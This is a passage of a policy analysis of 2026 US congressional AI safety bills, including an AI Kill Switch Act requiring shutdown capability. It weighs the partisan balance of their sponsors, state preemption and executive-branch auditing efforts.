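| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu | Moran | Developers must be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems |

The table lists five Democrats and four Republicans, a nearly even split, but omits three other original cosponsors of the July FRONTIER Act. Four Democrats and one Republican back the three newest proposals. Members of both parties seem interested in severe risk, but most support for the strongest rules comes from Democrats.

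The change in the FRONTIER Act suggests one reason. Obernolte sponsored the July version, which was meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The revised version does not override stronger state laws, and he has not formally signed on, although Trahan says they are still talking. He may object to how it treats the states or to something else. The election had also made Republican partners less necessary for passing a bill in the House.

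Celeste Maloy of Utah, the only Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, gives different reasons for it than her partners do. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs says no industry gets to police itself and talks about civil penalties and emergency powers. Maloy says companies should show that "they've done their homework". She also says the bill gives them clear rules and leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

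The count leaves out a good deal. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. A day later, Trahan and Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Sponsorship also doesn't show how a party would vote, and any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the next one.

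Counting sponsors also leaves out the executive branch, where Republicans have done more than the table suggests. Hashim and colleagues note that Schiff's bill would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. The White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. An analyst respected on the right might do more good advising that task force than looking for a second Republican sponsor.
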